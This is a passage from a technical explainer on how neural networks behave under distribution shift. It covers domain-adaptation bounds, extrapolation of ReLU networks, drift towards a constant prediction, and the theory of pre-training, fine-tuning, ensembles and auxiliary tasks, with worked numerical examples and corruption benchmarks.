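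Calculating λ requires target labels. An engineer with enough target labels to estimate λ could measure the classifier's target error directly and would not need the bound. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues list contain some term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

A better proof could not remove this difficulty. Suppose the training photographs were all taken by day, and imagine two targets with identical night photographs but opposite labels, so that every photograph labelled "cat" in one is labelled "dog" in the other. The training data are the same in both cases, so a learner produces the same classifier. That classifier gets each night photograph right for one target and wrong for the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. Unlabelled night photographs would not help, because both targets contain the same ones.

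One of these targets is absurd, but nothing in the training data rules it out. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes more generally that a model can generalize to a new distribution only if that distribution is related in some way to the training environments. Without target labels, a network's behavior at night depends on its design, its training method and even its initial weights, and these may not suit the target.

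### Why aligned features are not enough

Based on this bound, engineers can adapt a model using unlabelled target data by training an encoder whose features have the same distribution in both domains, which makes d small, together with a head that has low source error. In one widely used method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second network learns to identify an input's domain from its features, while the encoder learns to produce features that make the second network fail.

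Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that an encoder and head can achieve both goals perfectly and still get every target input wrong. In their example, each input is a single number x.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | evenly spread from −1 to 0 | evenly spread from 1 to 2 |
| Inputs with label 1 | above −1/2 | below 3/2 |
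| Feature | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| Range of features | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Features with label 1 | above 1/2 | below 1/2 |

Before encoding, a rule that gives label 1 to every x between −1/2 and 3/2, and label 0 to the rest, is correct in both domains. The encoder then shifts both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1, where their distributions are identical. But this gives the source input −0.25, with label 1, and the target input 1.75, with label 0, the same feature, 0.75. Whatever the head outputs for 0.75 is right in one domain and wrong in the other, and the same is true of every other feature value. The source and target errors therefore add up to 100%, so a head with no source errors is wrong on the whole target.

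The Ben-David bound still holds. If H consists of rules that pick out an interval, encoding lowers ½d from 1 to 0 and raises λ from 0 to 1. The whole difference is now in λ, which engineers can't measure, instead of d, which they can. The same happens in the cats and dogs example if the encoder represents only the setting. For every head, the error rates before and after the reversal then add up to 100%.

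This example also shows that the same change can be a covariate shift in the original inputs and a concept shift in the features. A single rule labels the inputs from both domains correctly, but the correct label for a given feature depends on the domain.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit for every method that aligns features. If the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains, the source and target errors have a minimum sum that grows as the encoder brings the feature distributions closer together. This happens because a head that receives the same distribution of features in both domains produces the same distribution of predictions. Suppose half the animals are cats by day and 90% are cats at night. With perfect alignment, the head predicts the same share of cats in both, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40%.

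Their general formula is looser and guarantees a total of only about 7% in this case. It guarantees nothing in their one-dimensional example, where the two classes are equally common in both domains. Matching class proportions is therefore not enough to make alignment safe.

They then trained DANN on three digit datasets (handwritten, postal and house numbers) whose class proportions differ. In all four pairings they tried, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They saw a similar pattern with datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. The theory predicts this pattern, although a decline during long training could have other causes.

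### Straight lines and growing confidence

These bounds cover every classifier in a class, including many that training would never produce. To predict how a trained network behaves on inputs far from its training data, we need to look at how it computes its outputs.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it moves outwards along a ray, crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region. Once it is in that final region, the output plotted against α is a straight line.

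This argument does not establish how far out the last boundary lies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line. They assume the "neural tangent kernel regime", in which the network is infinitely wide and training proceeds in infinitesimal steps. Under this assumption, the difference between the network's slope and its final slope shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99.

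A ReLU network can therefore continue a pattern correctly only if the pattern is nearly straight along each direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well when the training inputs covered every direction, but much less well when one input never varied or some inputs took only negative values. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious features may cause similar failures. If camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate wrongly to them.

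In a classifier, the straight line is a score that the head converts into a probability. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every input x, the confidence in some class approaches 100% as α grows. The main condition is that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the final region, which is very likely in a trained network. For example, if the dog score is 0.5α, the probability of a dog rises from 62% at α = 1 to 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20, even though the input has not become more like a dog.

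Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate a classifier, only means the effect appears farther from the training data. Other kinds of network do not have the problem. A radial basis function network, for example, scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples. This similarity falls to zero with distance, so the network gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

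Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, so α cannot grow indefinitely. To reduce unwarranted confidence within that range, they added noise images to the training data and penalised the network for being confident about them, or about the nearby variations that raised its confidence most. Confidence then also fell on photographs from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

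### Other activation functions

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested how much of this applies to networks without ReLU. They trained networks with 64 hidden units to compute x² from inputs between −3 and 3, then gave them larger inputs.

A ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of the correct 36. Sigmoid units flatten in both directions, so the sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These values depend on which units are still active at each end, and neither equals 9, the correct value at the edge of the training range.

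GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. Although a single GELU unit rises in one direction and is flat in the other, the network's output kept rising on both sides, because units with positive input weights supplied the slope on one side and units with negative weights supplied it on the other. The output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the correct value at both points is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks with different widths and random seeds, 14 kept rising on both sides.

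Xu and colleagues had earlier found that a network extrapolates well when its activation resembles the target function, such as a tanh network learning tanh. Rocha and colleagues generalize this to the criterion that a model is exact outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A ReLU network can learn |x|, which consists of two straight lines, and extrapolate it almost without error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if trained on only three, it misses the other forty-seven.

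The criterion concerns exactness, and most classifiers need much less than that. A classifier can correctly identify 80% of the cats in photographs taken at night without reproducing the process that generates photographs. For such tasks, the criterion offers little help in predicting how much accuracy a classifier will keep on unfamiliar inputs.

### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about networks with many inputs, such as those that process photographs or text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a constant. The constant was close to the best guess that a model could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution:

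c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N training answers and L is the training loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, c* is the proportion of each class in the training data. With squared error, it is the average training answer.

A classifier whose output drifts towards c* can still be confident. Given a fox, a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs approaches 50% for each, but if 90% of the training animals are cats, it approaches 90% confidence in "cat".

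Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how later layers process features. Each layer multiplies a feature vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias. After training, the matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, those in which features of training inputs mostly lie. Suppose a layer uses only the first of three features. A familiar vector (10, 1, 1) then contributes 10 and an unfamiliar one (3, 7, 6) contributes 3, although the two are almost equally long. The next layer receives a weaker signal and may lose more of it. If three layers in a row each pass on 40% of the usual signal, only about 6% is left. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input.

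They checked these steps in a network trained on handwritten digits and another trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, by rotating the digits and adding noise to the photographs. As the distortion increased, the signal in the later layers weakened, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay in the directions that the weights act on. They also calculated what the network would output if a late layer received no signal, and the result was close to c*. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

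Their theorem applies to a simpler case, deep ReLU networks without biases, trained by an idealised form of gradient descent on input vectors of limited length. Each layer of such a network ends up responding to roughly one direction in its input. If the features of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component in that direction at even one layer, the network's final output is small. The experiments support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs have such features, but the theorem does not prove it. A further result covers networks with a bias in the last layer. That bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary, and it approximates c* if the classes have the same proportions among those examples as in the whole training set.

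The broader evidence comes from eight datasets, including everyday objects, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. For each test set, Kang and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could tell it from the training data, and how far the network's predictions were from c* on average. The easier the sets were to tell apart, the closer the predictions were to c*. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. Some models predicted a variance as well as a mean, and their variance grew as inputs became less familiar, so the pattern is not just that all outputs shrink towards zero.

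The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about their mistakes even on familiar data, so these predictions might have been closer to c* even if there had been no shift.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial images of digits were easier to tell from the training data than ordinary test images, yet the predictions for them were farther from c*. The signal in the network was also stronger, perhaps because an attack aligns features more closely with the weights. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards c*, but adding scattered noisy pixels moved them away, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network responded to the rough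 texture as it would to wrinkles.

Reverting to a constant can limit the damage if the constant is a cautious choice, though it doesn't make the prediction right. To test this, the researchers scored decisions at +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, and trained networks to predict these scores. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network that has reverted to the constant declines. On four datasets, the score-predicting networks declined more often as the shift grew, and outscored standard classifiers by a growing margin. The standard classifiers were a weak baseline, however, because they almost never declined, and a threshold on their confidence would have let them do so.

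A decoder trained with squared error has no such safeguard. Its output drifts towards the average training output with no sign of uncertainty. Rocha and colleagues consider this more dangerous in some respects than an output that grows without limit, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

### Two kinds of distance

The two accounts can both hold because they describe different ways an input can be far from the training data. Hein and colleagues keep increasing an input's norm while holding its direction fixed. Rotation, noise and changes of style alter an image's content while its norm stays bounded, and they turn its features away from the directions that later layers use.

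The same network can become less confident on some unfamiliar inputs and more confident on others. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. Suppose a familiar photograph gets a score of 4, or 98% confidence, and a sketch gets 0.4, or 60%. The prediction for the sketch is closer to 50%, as Kang and colleagues would expect. If every pixel value in the sketch is multiplied by 20, the score becomes 8, which is more than 99.9% confidence. An ordinary image file does not allow such values, but a sensor with no fixed upper limit on its readings might produce them.

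Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results differently. They point out that probabilities are bounded, that many networks contain normalization layers, which keep features within a standard range, and that when an input has many dimensions, a network's output can depend almost entirely on its biases. Their own diverging networks had one input, no normalization and an unbounded output.

The limit on probabilities cannot explain the behavior of classifiers, because a probability can approach 100%, the opposite of a cautious guess, and still be within the limit. Normalization does not seem essential either, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without it. The number of input values is a more convincing factor. A single number can leave the training range only by becoming too large or too small, whereas a photograph has thousands of pixel values, and its features can turn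 away from those seen in training in many directions.

On this account, confidence depends on how strongly the later layers respond to an input's features, and an unfamiliar input can still produce a strong response. Adversarial images are designed to do this, and spurious features may do it in ordinary use. For example, a cat on a lawn gives the head the same grass features that helped it recognise dogs in training. When the response stays strong, there is no reason to expect confidence to fall towards 50%. This would fit the face classifiers that Yu and colleagues examined, which confidently labelled blond men as not blond.

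## What theory predicts for the three remedies

The theorems on straight lines and drifting outputs concern networks trained in the ordinary way. Other theoretical results cover the remedies. Those for pre-training, fine-tuning and auxiliary tasks come from linear models small enough to work through by hand, so for deep networks they are predictions to test, not guarantees. The result for ensembles is an identity that holds for any set of classifiers.

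### Pre-training decides what the data leave open

Cohen-Wang and colleagues analysed logistic regression, which computes a score w·x from an input x and converts it into a probability. Training starts from initial weights, either random or pre-trained, and lowers the loss by gradient descent. For a training example x with label y (1 for a dog, −1 for a cat), each step changes the weights by

η · y · x / (1 + e^(y w·x))

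where η is the learning rate. Whatever the label, this is a multiple of x. Training can therefore only add combinations of training inputs to the weights, and any part of the initial weights perpendicular to all those inputs stays as it was. In the directions that the inputs do cover, the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. The result is

final weights = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the training inputs)

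where w* depends only on the training data.

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier has two inputs. The first measures the animal's snout, and the second measures how its fur reflects the camera's infrared lamp. All the training photographs were taken during the day, when the lamp is off, so the second input is always zero. Training brings the first weight to 2 and leaves the second at its initial value. Random initial weights of (0.1, −1.5) therefore end at (2, −1.5), and pre-trained weights of (0.5, 1) end at (2, 1).

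On a daytime photograph (1, 0), both classifiers compute a score of 2, or an 88% probability of a dog. On a night photograph (0.5, 1), the first computes −0.5, or 38%, and the second computes 2, or 88%. If the animal is a dog, pre-training has corrected the mistake, although no test on daytime photographs could have distinguished the two classifiers.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that pre-trained weights are better than random ones. If pre-training had set the second weight to −3, the night score would be −2 and the probability of a dog only 12%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a real case like this, found by other researchers. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and CIFAR-10 doesn't. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet remained highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, unlike networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

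Pre-training has no such influence on a spurious feature that varies in the training data. Suppose the only input in the earlier example is the setting, coded as 1 for outdoors and −1 for indoors, which predicts the animal correctly 90% of the time. The loss is lowest at a weight of ln 9, about 2.2, and training reaches that weight from any starting value. So when the proportions reverse, the classifier makes the same mistakes with or without pre-training.

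Theory predicts that pre-training can raise effective robustness to out-of-support shifts but not to in-support ones. A larger pre-training dataset should not change this. Pre-training should also correct different mistakes than methods that remove bias from the training data, so combining them should help more than using either alone.

This prediction goes beyond the theorem. The theorem concerns the span of the training inputs, which is everything that can be made by adding and scaling them. The span is far larger than the set of plausible photographs. For example, dividing every pixel value in a daytime training photograph by ten makes it look like night, but the result is still a multiple of the original and so lies within the span. By the theorem, pre-training cannot affect the score on that image. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present the step from "outside the span" to "unlike the training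 data" as an intuition and test it on deep networks.

Real networks also break the theorem's conditions. One condition is that the inputs leave some directions unused, but real measurements usually vary a little in every direction. If the infrared reading had a standard deviation of 0.01 in the training data instead of zero, the data would eventually determine its weight too. But learning would be about 10,000 times slower than for an input with a standard deviation of 1, so the pre-trained value could easily persist through a training run of normal length. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, counteracts this by shrinking weights that the data do not support.

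The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum. The loss has none if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, because scaling those weights up always lowers it. Deep networks often fit their training data that well.

The most important difference between logistic regression and a deep network is that logistic regression has no encoder to train. A deep network's initial weights affect which features it learns, even from familiar data. A pre-trained language model may therefore generalize better from the few training examples that contradict a spurious feature, such as the 10% of cats that are outdoors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that pre-training can help a little in this way, so its benefit on such shifts should be small but may not be zero.

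### Fine-tuning changes features unevenly

In logistic regression, whatever pre-training contributed in the unused directions survives intact. This is no longer true once a head sits on top of an encoder, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Their model has a linear encoder B and a linear head v, and its prediction for x is v·Bx. Fine-tuning changes both to reduce the squared error. One step on an example (x, y) changes the encoder by

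ΔB = 2η (y − v·Bx) v xᵀ

If a new input u is perpendicular to every training input x (xᵀu = 0), its features Bu never change. The head adapts to the features of the training inputs, which do change, so it no longer fits the features of u.

The smallest example has two inputs and one feature. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂, so the correct overall weights are (1, 1). The pre-trained encoder computes 0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂, which is correct except for its scale. In the training data, x₂ is always zero.

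Linear probing fits the head to the data, giving 1.414. The overall weights are then 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (1, 1), which is correct even for inputs unlike the training data.

Fine-tuning with the head v starting at zero changes both v and the encoder's first weight b₁. Each changes at a rate proportional to the other, so v² and b₁² grow equally fast and v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training stops when v × b₁ = 1, because the model then fits the training data perfectly. Solving the two equations gives v = 0.884 and b₁ = 1.132. The encoder's second weight is still 0.707, so the overall weights are (1, 0.62) and the model outputs 0.62 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

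The outcome depends on the initial head, which engineers usually choose at random:

| Initial head | Overall weights after fine-tuning | Answer for (0, 1); correct answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.414, from linear probing | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.80) | 0.80 |
| 0 | (1, 0.62) | 0.62 |
| −1 | (1, −0.80) | −0.80 |

In the last row the encoder's first weight has changed sign to suit a negative head, while the second weight has not.

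Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error of fine-tuning. If the new inputs vary equally in all directions, it is

root-mean-square OOD error ≥ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε

Here k is the number of features, w is the vector of correct overall weights, and ε is the error in the pre-trained encoder. The largest angle between the directions the encoder responds to and those missing from the training data is θ, and φ measures how far the initial head is from the ideal one. In the example with a head of zero, the bound is 0.24 and the actual error is 0.38.

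This bound holds throughout training, so stopping early cannot bring the error below it. It disappears if φ is zero, which is the argument for starting with a good head. Counterintuitively, a worse encoder lowers the bound. Kumar and colleagues explain that its errors could in principle cancel those from fine-tuning, although they consider this unlikely.

They also prove that as the pre-trained encoder approaches perfection, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On familiar data, fine-tuning has the lower error if the encoder is imperfect, because it can adjust the encoder to fit the data, whereas no head can fully correct the encoder's error.

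Linear probing should therefore be more accurate than fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs if the encoder is good and the shift is large. Fine-tuning should be more accurate on familiar inputs, and also on unfamiliar ones if the encoder is poor or the shift is small. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) should combine the advantages of both, because the head already fits the features when the encoder starts to change.

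The theoretical case for LP-FT is weaker than the case against ordinary fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT avoids distortion assumes a perfect encoder, with which linear probing alone would already have no error. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that LP-FT only delays distortion. In the networks it analyses, linear probing doesn't give the pre-trained features their ideal weights even with unlimited data, so the head has to readjust once full fine-tuning starts, and the features change with it.

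Fine-tuning affects familiar and unfamiliar inputs more similarly in deep networks than in the linear model, where features do not move at all for inputs perpendicular to the training data. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to classify animals, its features moved by an average of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The features moved less for unfamiliar animals, as predicted, but only by about 11%.

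The network's design is probably part of the reason. A ResNet-50's first layer processes patches of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers each, rather than whole images. Even a modest set of photographs is likely to vary in all 147 directions, so training can change any part of that layer. New animals also share much of their appearance with old ones, so their photographs are far from perpendicular to the training data.

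*FACT* (2026), which uses the same gradient argument to choose fine-tuning examples, also calls the linear analysis a simplification. Kumar and colleagues leave open what happens with non-linear activations, explicit regularization and different learning rates for different layers, all of which are common in practice.

### Ensembles gain where their members disagree

The result for ensembles uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a classifier's probabilities and the correct ones, 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use the following identity:

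average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = variance of the members' predictions

To derive it, take one class whose correct probability is t. Let p be a member's probability for it and p̄ the average over members. Writing p − t as (p − p̄) + (p̄ − t) and squaring gives

average of (p − t)² = (p̄ − t)² + average of (p − p̄)²

The cross term vanishes because the differences p − p̄ average to zero. Adding up the classes gives the identity.

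For example, suppose a photograph shows a dog, and two networks give "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, a gain of 0.08. Each network's probability differs from the average by 0.2 on both classes, so the variance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which equals the gain.

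The ensemble scores better than the average member but worse than the first network, which scored 0.02. Averaging is still useful because the owner doesn't know beforehand which network will be right. It doesn't help when the networks make the same error. If both gave "dog" a probability of 0.1, each would score 1.62, and so would the ensemble.

Adding members to an ensemble does not remove the error they share. Suppose that 80% of the members' average squared error comes from a shared part and the rest is independent between members. Averaging the outputs of five members reduces the squared error to 0.8 + 0.2/5, or 84% of the average for a single member, and no number of members can reduce it below 80%.

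Computing the variance doesn't require labels, so the owner of a night camera can find out exactly how much an ensemble improves on its members' average Brier score without knowing either score. The members' average score is at least as large as the variance, because the ensemble's own score cannot be negative. The variance sets no upper limit on that average, so agreement between members is not evidence that they are right.

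Averaging also makes the ensemble less confident than its members are on average. Abe and colleagues measure uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and show that the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds the members' average by the same variance. In the example, the members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34, and the ensemble's is 0.42. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident, but can make the ensemble underconfident if they are well calibrated.

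An ensemble should therefore help on shifted data to the extent that its members disagree there. The identity always holds, so experiments have to establish whether disagreement grows on unfamiliar inputs. Theory gives reasons for expecting either result. In the logistic regression example, networks with different random starts end with the same first weight and different second weights. They agree on every daytime photograph and disagree at night, so their disagreement correctly flags the unfamiliar photographs. However, if they all start from the same pre-trained weights, they end with the same weights and never disagree. They would also agree if their outputs all drifted towards the constant that Kang and colleagues describe.

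The identity also does not imply effective robustness, because it applies equally to familiar data. An ensemble should therefore improve on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and it may only move along the line that relates ID to OOD accuracy. Abe and colleagues tested both questions on ensembles of image classifiers.

The identity holds for any set of networks, but people often apply it to things it does not cover, such as accuracy. Suppose three networks choose between two classes and give the correct class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two of the networks are right, but the average of all three is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong. The ensemble's Brier score is still better than the members' average, 0.79 against 0.86. The identity also does not apply to averaging the networks' weights, because it covers only averages of predictions.

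### Auxiliary tasks help if they share a cause with the main one

*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has the closest result for multi-task training. It considers problems where labels are scarce but other information about every input is easy to get. A model can use this auxiliary information as an extra input or learn to predict it as an extra task.

Suppose the task is to predict crop yield y from a satellite image x, and the auxiliary information z consists of readings from other instruments. The main assumption is that a small set of hidden features h, computed from the image, influences both yield and readings:

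h = Bx

y = a·h + c·u + noise

z = Ah + Cu

Here u stands for influences that the image doesn't show, such as moisture deep in the soil. The matrices and vectors B, a, c, A and C stay the same everywhere. The distributions of x and u may change, but u must be independent of x and average zero in both the old and the new region.

To use z as an output, engineers first train a linear encoder to predict z from x through a layer with only as many units as h has features. Since u is independent of x, the encoder can predict only the part of z that comes from h. With enough unlabelled images, it finds only the directions in x that determine h. They then fit a head on the labelled images to predict y from the layer's outputs.

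A numerical example shows why this helps under covariate shift. Let the image have two measurements, greenness x₁ and haze x₂, and let the only hidden feature be greenness. In the labelled images, the squares of x₁ add up to 100 and those of x₂ to just 1, because there is hardly any haze, and the two are uncorrelated. Let the part of yield that the image cannot explain have variance 1. Ordinary least squares, fitted to both measurements, then has an expected squared error, beyond what is unavoidable, of

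x₁²/100 + x₂²/1

For a familiar image (1, 0.1), this is 0.02. For an image (1, 3) from a hazy region, it is 9.01, because the model learned a weight for haze from almost no evidence. The model with the auxiliary task has already learned to ignore haze, so its error is x₁²/100, or 0.01 for both images. The auxiliary task therefore reduces the error by 0.01 on the familiar image and by 9 on the hazy one.

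Xie and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the auxiliary task never raises the expected error for any new input, so it can't raise the average error under any covariate shift.

Using z as an input has the opposite strengths. The readings depend on u as well as h, so a model that receives both the image and the readings can work out u. With enough labelled examples, it therefore predicts yield on familiar data more accurately than any model that receives only the image.

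In a new region, however, a model that also takes the auxiliary readings as inputs can do worse than one that uses only the image. Xie and colleagues construct a case in which one of the readings has no effect on y. Least squares will still give it a small weight by chance, say 0.02. If the reading stays between −1 and 1 in the training data, this weight adds an error of at most 0.02 there, but a reading of 100 in the new region adds an error of 2, which the image-only model avoids.

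In theory, auxiliary inputs should do best on familiar data, while auxiliary outputs should be safer on unfamiliar data. *In-N-Out* proposes a method of the same name that aims to combine these advantages. A model with auxiliary inputs first labels many unlabelled images from the old region. A second model, pre-trained to predict z, then learns from these labels using only the image as input. In the linear setting, as the noise in y approaches zero, the second model's excess error on new data becomes negligible compared with that of a model using auxiliary outputs alone.

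The assumption of a shared cause is the most likely to fail. If yield also depended on haze and the readings did not, pre-training would discard haze, and the head could not learn to use it from any number of labelled images. This is a simple form of negative transfer. The method also needs at least as many readings as hidden features, so a single reading cannot identify five features. If the soil in the new region is wetter on average, u no longer averages zero. The same image then goes with a higher yield, which is a concept shift, and predicting z during pre-training does not correct it.

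The theorem also requires more labelled examples than input measurements, which is rare for images. The paper's experiment on faces used 1% of a dataset of about 200,000 pictures, or about 2,000, while each picture had 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours). The theorem's setting also differs from those of the pre-training and fine-tuning theorems, where the training data miss some directions altogether, because haze does vary slightly in the labelled images.

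In the linear model, unlabelled images from the old region are enough, because a linear relation learned there holds everywhere. The relation a deep network learns between image and readings may not hold in the new region, so the network probably needs unlabelled images from there as well. Its encoder may also be wide enough to keep haze along with everything else, which would remove the benefit of discarding haze.

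The proof covers sequential training, in which the encoder is frozen before the head learns the main task. Multi-task training usually updates the encoder for all tasks at once, so the main task can still lead it to learn features that work only on the labelled data.

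## Experiments on encoders: corrupted images, lost shape cues and brain recordings

Researchers can more easily tell whether the encoder or the head causes a mistake if they create the shift themselves and examine the encoder's features as well as the final output.

### Corrupting the same photographs

The standard test on corrupted images is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, producing 75 corrupted copies of each photograph. The corruptions cover noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Researchers are not supposed to train networks on these corruptions before testing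 them.

The usual score is the mean corruption error. For each corruption, researchers add up a classifier's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. They then average the 15 ratios. If a classifier's errors under fog add up to 250 points and AlexNet's to 400, its ratio for fog is 62.5%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps corruptions that are hard for every network from dominating the average.

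If a classifier gets the original image right and the corrupted copy wrong, the corruption must have caused the mistake. But the score is a poor guide to how many mistakes to expect in use, because it gives every corruption and severity equal weight. A garden camera, for example, might record fog on ten mornings a year but compress every picture. Researchers have also widely used ImageNet-C to compare ensembles with single networks.

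### How far the features move

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far nine of these corruptions move an encoder's features, because error rates don't show what happens inside the network. They tested four encoders from OpenAI's CLIP family, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and two from Meta's DINOv2 family, trained on 142 million unlabelled images. They made versions of each photograph at five evenly spaced settings of each corruption, such as JPEG qualities from 30 to 70, and compared the resulting feature vectors.

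These encoders scale every feature vector to length 1, so all the vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1. One measure of movement uses the two versions that are farthest apart:

(1 − smallest cosine similarity between any two versions) / 2

The other, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the versions. Both are 0 if the features don't move, but they differ when the features spread in several directions. For three vectors spaced 120° apart on a circle, the first measure gives 0.75 and DivergenceRadius gives its maximum of 1. Because of the scaling, neither measure could detect the shrinking feature norms that Kang and colleagues describe.

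Among encoders of similar size, the outputs of vision transformers shifted less than those of ResNets under every corruption. Differences by training method or size were less consistent. With the same architecture, DINOv2 had a lower average DivergenceRadius than CLIP under JPEG compression (0.038 versus 0.084) but a higher one under defocus blur (0.146 versus 0.108). The outputs of larger encoders generally shifted more than those of smaller ones in the CLIP family, but less in the DINOv2 family.

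These movements are small in absolute terms. If the radius is 0.146, no two versions of a photograph can be more than about 17° apart. Even so, accuracy fell under every corruption. Liu and colleagues tested two ImageNet classifiers. The CLIP classifier has no trained head and picks the label whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The DINOv2 classifier uses a linear head. A separate DINOv2 model estimates the depth of each pixel in indoor photographs.

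| Corruption | CLIP classifier: points of accuracy lost (from 68.4%) | DINOv2 classifier: points of accuracy lost (from 86.6%) | DINOv2 depth model: rise in error (from 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 0.03 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.04 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
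| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

The classifiers differ in encoder, size and head, so it isn't clear why the DINOv2 classifier lost less.

Corruptions that moved features more tended to reduce accuracy more. Across the nine corruptions, average DivergenceRadius had a correlation of 0.92 with the CLIP classifier's loss and 0.89 with the DINOv2 classifier's. On the indoor photographs, frost moved the features most and raised the depth error most, by about a third. On ImageNet, however, defocus blur moved CLIP's features most, but glass blur reduced its classifier's accuracy more. This is possible because a small shift towards the text vector of a wrong label can change the prediction, while a larger shift in another direction may not.

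Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the movement by fine-tuning CLIP on 20,000 photographs and compressed copies of them. One term in the loss rewarded the encoder for giving both versions similar features. A second term, with weight λ, rewarded it for keeping the original photograph's features unchanged from before fine-tuning. With λ = 0, DivergenceRadius fell from 0.084 to 0.01, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.4% to 0.16%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. An encoder can satisfy the first term by giving every photograph nearly the same features, but then a classifier can barely tell the photographs apart. With λ = 1, the radius fell to 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%. The accuracy figures are for uncompressed photographs, so they don't show whether the new encoder makes fewer mistakes on compressed ones.

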